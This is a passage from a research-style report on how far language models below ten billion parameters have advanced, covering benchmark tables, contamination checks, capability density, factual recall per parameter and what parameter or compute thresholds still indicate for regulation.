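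Hints might give that much warning, but van Adrichem and colleagues haven't tried them on dangerous abilities. For long tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, they suggest starting the model partway through a successful attempt. They estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's test of this kind costs $3,000 to $5,000 for a leading model. At that price, the 100,000 attempts that PassUntil allows for a single problem would cost at least $300 million, so repeated sampling is practical only for shorter tasks or much cheaper models.

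Developers are better able to make these forecasts than governments, because they can train small models on the same data as the large one and test snapshots of the large one during training. A government that sees only finished models from different companies has to rely on noisier comparisons. It would probably learn more by asking for the results of small models and snapshots, with their margins of error, than by relying on a fixed parameter count. Scores at chance level shouldn't reassure developers or governments, because the next model could still score higher.

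Testing during training can help when a forecast fails. The rapid rise in the OLMo 2 letter scores came about 8% of the way through the smaller model's planned run and 3% of the way through the larger one's. A developer who found a dangerous ability that early could still stop training or add safeguards before finishing the model.

None of these methods can predict an ability that nobody has thought to test for. NeuNeu could handle unfamiliar tasks only because researchers had already written the tests and measured the model's early scores on them. PassUntil needs a way to recognize success, fine-tuning needs examples of the task, and hints need worked solutions. For unknown abilities, developers and governments still depend on people exploring what a new model can do and writing tests for what they find.

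## What can models below ten billion parameters do now, and what does size still limit?

Small models now do well on MMLU and on much harder tests. In March 2026, Qwen released models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and compared them with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more than ten times their size. MMLU-Redux is a re-checked selection of MMLU questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, so random guessing scores about 10%.

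| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 88.8 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.1 | 82.5 | 80.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 76.2 | 81.7 | 80.1 |
| HMMT, November 2025 (competition mathematics) | 76.8 | 82.9 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 55.8 | 65.6 | 82.7 |

The nine-billion-parameter model matches the larger one on exam questions but is 17 points behind on programming. Qwen reports much lower scores for its 0.8-billion-parameter model, 48.5% on MMLU-Redux and 29.7% on MMLU-Pro, though both are well above chance.

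These scores aren't directly comparable with those of GPT-3. It was a base model that had to answer immediately with a letter, whereas Qwen tuned its models after pre-training, and by default they write out their reasoning before answering. Base models give a fairer comparison with the old threshold. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two that Vollmer built alone from scratch. Praxis, with 2.9 billion parameters, scored 50.9% on MMLU without solved examples, and Logos, with 10.2 billion, scored 54.0%.

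Praxis was also trained with less than half the compute of the old threshold, which Wei and Tay put at 10²² FLOP. It uses only some of its parameters for each token, so pre-training on 805 billion tokens took about 4.5·10²¹ FLOP. That is about a seventieth of what OpenAI used to train the largest GPT-3, which scored 43.9%.

Some models of about one billion parameters score little better than guessing on MMLU. Meta trained its base model Llama 3.2 1B on nine trillion tokens, using roughly fifteen times as much compute as Praxis, but the model scores only about 32%. Qwen2-0.5B has less than half as many parameters and scores 45.3%. At this size, how a developer trains a model can matter more than its parameter count or compute.

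### Software and agent tasks

Newer small models can also carry out tasks with many steps. In September 2026, MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters (MBZUAI, 2026). *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, from the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), compares the seven-billion-parameter model with others of similar size.

| Test | K2 Horizon 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.2-8B | Gemma 4-12B |
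|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 73.3 | 65.7 | 66.5 | 63.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 70.6 | 50.8 | 47.7 | 30.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 39.1 | 29.2 | 18.4 | 27.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 18.6 | 14.9 | 9.7 | 15.7 |

The largest model in the table does worst on SWE-bench Verified, 40 points behind the smallest. Differences in training outweigh differences in size here too. But K2 Horizon 7B still fails most of the command-line tasks and completed only 25.8% of the tasks on a bank customer-service test, compared with 7.0% for Qwen3.5-9B.

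Models below ten billion parameters are improving, but the best models of about 30 billion are still clearly ahead. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, combines its results into a score called the Progress Index. Its *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* lists the 3.7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon at 242, MiniCPM5-2B at 221 and Qwen3.5 2B at 177. Its *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists K2 Horizon 7B at 263, slightly above Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 254 but well below Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B at 303.

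### Could the models have seen the questions?

A model can score well because its training text contained the test questions, a problem known as contamination. MMLU is especially vulnerable because its questions come from free websites and the benchmark has been public since 2020.

Vollmer tried to prevent this by removing training text that shared a sequence of 13 tokens with a test. Praxis still scored 50.9%, so a small model can evidently score well above chance without training on verbatim copies of the questions. But the filter would miss reworded or translated questions, and it doesn't prevent training on similar exam questions, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found could raise scores considerably.

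New competition problems are a better check. Qwen reports that its nine-billion-parameter model scored 83.2% on the February 2025 problems of HMMT, a mathematics tournament for school students. IFM lists the model's score as 65.7% on the February 2026 problems, which appeared shortly before its release. The drop could mean that the model had seen some of the older problems. It seems less likely that the 2026 problems were harder, because Logos scored 62.9% on the 2025 set and 63.6% on the 2026 set. But each set has only about thirty problems, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about seven points. The two tests of the Qwen model may also have used different settings.

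Even if contamination caused the whole drop, the lower score would still show substantial ability. The problems require a worked-out answer, so guesses are almost never right.

### What lowered the threshold?

The easiest change to measure is the amount of text per parameter. In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 654-million-parameter model on 6.2 trillion tokens. That is about 9,500 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for the largest GPT-3. Training took about 2.4·10²² FLOP, nearly the same as for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is twenty times as large.

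Developers also choose training text more carefully. Yang and colleagues discard low-quality documents, rewrite mediocre ones and use the best as a basis for synthetic text. They argue that small models are more sensitive to bad data, because a large model can partly make up for it by training on more text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileMoE*, report that their small models, trained on about six trillion tokens, match or beat competing models trained on 9 to 11 trillion. Their models also have a different design, so better data alone can't explain the result.

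A third method is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger or more specialized one. IFM's *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF* lists separate teachers for mathematics and code, for science, and for following instructions. Yang and colleagues use on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own answer and a teacher then shows it which tokens it should have considered more or less likely at each point. The small model therefore learns from its own mistakes, instead of only copying answers it might never have started to write.

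Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found in *Densing Law of LLMs* that the distillation methods common at the time usually gave smaller models less ability per parameter than the originals. Distillation also makes compute figures harder to interpret, because the figure for a small model normally leaves out the compute used for its teachers.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Together with distillation, this has taught small models to write long solutions in which they test and correct their own steps. Writing out the steps partly makes up for having fewer layers, as it does in arithmetic.

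Results from Logos suggest that training after pre-training helps mathematics more than knowledge. The base model did worse than other open models of similar size, which Vollmer attributes mainly to training on far less text. After further training, Logos came second of 30 models in mathematics and solved 67.5% of the problems in the 2025 AIME competition, but it remained weak at code and factual recall.

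It is unclear how much each change contributed, because developers usually adopt several at once. Some do test single changes. Chen and colleagues varied the number of experts and their size separately, and Vollmer compared optimizers in short training runs. But those experiments compare network designs and training algorithms, so they don't show how much small models gained from more text, distillation or reinforcement learning.

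### Total and active parameters

For some models, it isn't even obvious whether they are below ten billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has a total number of parameters, which the computer must store, and a smaller number of active parameters, which it uses for each token. Chen and colleagues give simple formulas for what each one costs:

memory for the weights in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter / 8

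operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The table applies them to several models, assuming that each parameter is stored in four bits, a common way to fit a model on a phone or laptop.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileMoE-L | 5.3 billion | 0.9 billion | 2.7 GB | 1.8 billion |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 18 billion |
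| K2 Horizon 36B | 36 billion | 4 billion | 18 GB | 8 billion |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 199 GB | 34 billion |

K2 Horizon 36B needs four times as much memory for its parameters as Qwen3.5-9B but does less than half as much computation per token. It is small by active parameters but fairly large by total parameters. Both models need somewhat more memory in practice, because the computer also has to store intermediate results.

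Vollmer's models further complicate the parameter count because they run every token through the same layers twice. Logos uses 1.18 billion parameters in each pass, so it does as much computation as an ordinary model with 2.36 billion.

A smaller model needs less memory but doesn't always use less computation. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), the nine-billion-parameter model, which fits on a laptop, wrote about 260 million tokens on a set of tests, while the 397-billion-parameter model wrote 86 million. By the formula above, that took about 4.7·10¹⁸ operations for the small model, about 60% more than the 2.9·10¹⁸ for the large one.

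### How fast does ability per parameter grow?

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure progress in small models with a quantity they call capability density. It compares a model's actual size with the size that a standard reference model would need to get the same score:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

If a three-billion-parameter model scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion parameters would, its density is 4. To find the effective size, Xiao and colleagues did the following:

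1. They trained six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for how the loss on test answers falls with model size and training text.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that turns this loss into a test score. Most of the reference models were only guessing, so this step relied on larger open models.
3. For each model they wanted to assess, they worked backwards from its score to a loss and from the loss to a size, assuming that the reference model had trained on one trillion tokens.

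They applied this to 29 open base models and five benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and programming. The highest density reached at any time t, measured in days, followed the line

ln(density) = 0.007 × t + B

where B is a constant. Density therefore doubled every ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or about 3.3 months. This is the Densing Law. As an example, they give MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which matched or beat Mistral 7B four months later with about 35% of the parameters. The law predicts about 41%.

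The reference model is always trained on one trillion tokens, so training a model on more text than that raises its measured density. A rise in density can therefore come from better methods or simply from longer training. The law describes the best model at each date, so a typical new model will be less dense.

A rough check suggests that scores on knowledge-heavy tests have improved more slowly than the law implies. Gu and colleagues measured an MMLU score of 79.8% for Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024. Under the law, a model with about 0.6 billion parameters should match it 23 months later. Qwen's 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 48.5% on MMLU-Redux, and would still be far behind with ten more points. Qwen's four-billion-parameter model overtook Llama 3 70B with about a seventeenth of the parameters, which is still rapid progress, though the newer model had the advantage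 of written reasoning.

### Do facts need parameters?

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, proposes that developers can fit skills, but not facts, into fewer parameters. A skill such as addition is a short procedure that works for endless cases, whereas a fact such as the year a particular museum opened doesn't follow from anything else, so the model has to store it separately.

Li cites two estimates of how much factual information a model can store, 2 bits and 3.6 bits per parameter. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking out one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, however capable the model is. At those rates, a nine-billion-parameter model could hold between 18 and 32 billion bits, or 2.3 to 4.1 gigabytes, if it used every parameter for facts. It also has to store grammar and skills, so the real limit is lower. Li also quotes an estimate that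 memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

Adding numbers by a procedure can take far fewer parameters than storing the answers. At two bits per parameter, storing the sum of every pair of three-digit numbers would take about 5.5 million parameters. Five-digit numbers would take about 88 billion, and ten-digit numbers about 1.7·10²¹. Yet Papailiopoulos's coding agents trained a network that adds ten-digit numbers with 1,644 parameters.

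To measure facts separately from skills, Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty and removed 89 ambiguous ones. Topics include places, institutions and the work of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models, the share answered correctly rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The fitted line explains 91% of the variation between models and implies that a typical nine-billion-parameter model gets about 39% right. Accuracy at each level rises in an S-shaped curve at a different model size, and the average over all seven levels is nearly a straight line.

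Li then tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If factual knowledge followed the Densing Law, scores at a fixed size should rise by 1.29 points per month. The measured rise was 0.13 points per month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The table shows the same kind of estimate for standard benchmarks.

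| Test | Models | Rise per month at fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

Scores rose fastest on the tests that require the most reasoning and hardly at all on the one that tests only recall.

This is good evidence that factual recall has improved far more slowly than reasoning, but it doesn't show that recall per parameter is fixed, because the upper end of Li's interval is consistent with effective size doubling about every 14 months. The 16-point slope may also be somewhat too steep because of how Li chose the questions. Li sorted them with six models of increasing size and dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, which favours questions on which size helps. SimpleQA avoids this problem because other researchers wrote it, but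 that comparison includes only ten models.

Written reasoning doesn't make up for missing facts. Across 30 pairs of models, one with reasoning and one without, reasoning raised the average score by 2.3 points and didn't help on the most obscure questions. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual recall, compared with 41% for active parameters. This fits Jelassi and colleagues' finding that adding experts improves a model's memorization more than its reasoning.

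What a model knows depends on more than its size. Even for the most prominent places and institutions in Li's test, models gave the right founding or opening year only 47.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the name, presumably because texts mention the name far more often. Training a model to refuse when it is unsure also lowers its score without removing any knowledge.

A small model can get around its limited memory by looking things up, an exception Wei and colleagues allowed for in 2022. K2 Horizon 7B scores 59.0% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. IFM lists 54.9% for GPT-5, though it warns that the two scores may come from different test software. Searching well is a skill, so it may need far fewer parameters than remembering what a search would find.

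### How far behind the frontier?

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index that covers both small models and the strongest ones. Its tests change, so only scores from the same version are comparable. According to VentureBeat, version 4.0 had ten tests and dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three of the benchmarks developers quote most often. These scores all predate version 4.1, which replaced version 4.0 in June 2026.

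| Model | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading model, a score about twice that of the best model below ten billion parameters at the time. The nine-billion-parameter Qwen model comes close to much larger models on MMLU-Redux, but tests on which most models score about 90% can't show how far apart they are on harder work.

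When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1, Claude Fable 5's score dropped to 60. Anyone who compared the new figure with Qwen's old one would wrongly conclude that the gap had narrowed by five points.

The gap is largest in factual recall. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions, Qwen3.5-9B answered 14.7% correctly and gave wrong answers to about 70% instead of declining to answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 67.2% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1. The firm has since revised the test and may have changed it between the two measurements, but that wouldn't explain a difference of more than 50 points.

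Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from parameter count. Li estimates that Claude Fable 5 recalls about as much as an open model with 3.5 trillion parameters would, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. Artificial Analysis also finds that recall is strongly related to size among open models.

General scores depend less on size. In August 2026, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 scored 52 on the Intelligence Index (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). That was one point below open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

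### Useful for what?

Whether a small model is useful depends on how accurate the task requires it to be and what computer is available. A model for sorting messages on a laptop needs much less general knowledge than one for answering questions about obscure history reliably.

*Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (Cersosimo, 2026) tested nine models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on simple office tasks, such as picking out email addresses, judging whether a message was urgent and sorting items alphabetically. The models always answered with a single letter.

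| Model | Correct answers in the required format (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 3B | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.1 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 65.0 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 64.6 |
| Zephyr 3B | 54.2 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.8 |
| OLMo2 1B | 34.2 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 32.1 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 30.1 |

The questions have two, three or four options, and random guessing would get about 33% right. The three lowest-scoring models do no better than random guessing, and all three score below the 38% that always answering A would get. SmolLM2 1.7B scores 24 points less than the slightly smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, so size again explains only part of the difference.

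Cersosimo then trained some of the models further on examples of these tasks, using a single modest graphics processor. Accuracy rose by 27 points for Qwen Coder 3B and 26 for SmolLM2 1.7B, but by only 6 for the 135-million-parameter model. These gains were measured on just 108 test questions. The benchmark consists of variations on only 158 basic questions, so the training examples probably included close variants of the test questions. A company with one narrow, repetitive task might benefit from this kind of training, but the results don't show that it would help as much on new kinds of question.

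K2 Horizon 7B scores 70.6% on SWE-bench Verified. That success rate could be useful for software repair if a programmer checks each change, since a rejected attempt does little harm. It would be unacceptable for software that changes bank records without supervision.

### What a cut-off can still indicate

Parameter count is still a good guide to how much memory a model needs and a rough guide to how many facts it can recall without looking them up. Within one family of models trained in the same way, the larger model usually does better. But parameter count is a poor guide to mathematical or programming ability when the models come from different developers and years, as the 40-point gap on SWE-bench Verified between K2 Horizon 7B and the larger Gemma 4-12B shows.

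Training compute figures go out of date for a different reason, which is that algorithms become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. A model's expected score depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. The paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require about 1.7·10²⁵ in a year and 2.8·10²⁴ in two. The rate is an average over many abilities, and Li's results suggest that factual recall improves more slowly.

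Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) reports that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have missed them.

A compute limit can still identify developers with the resources for very large training runs, and Anthropic still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A regulator who wants to identify models with a particular ability would need to lower the limit regularly or test for the ability. Small models that learn from larger ones need particular attention, because training them can take little compute even if training the larger models took a lot.
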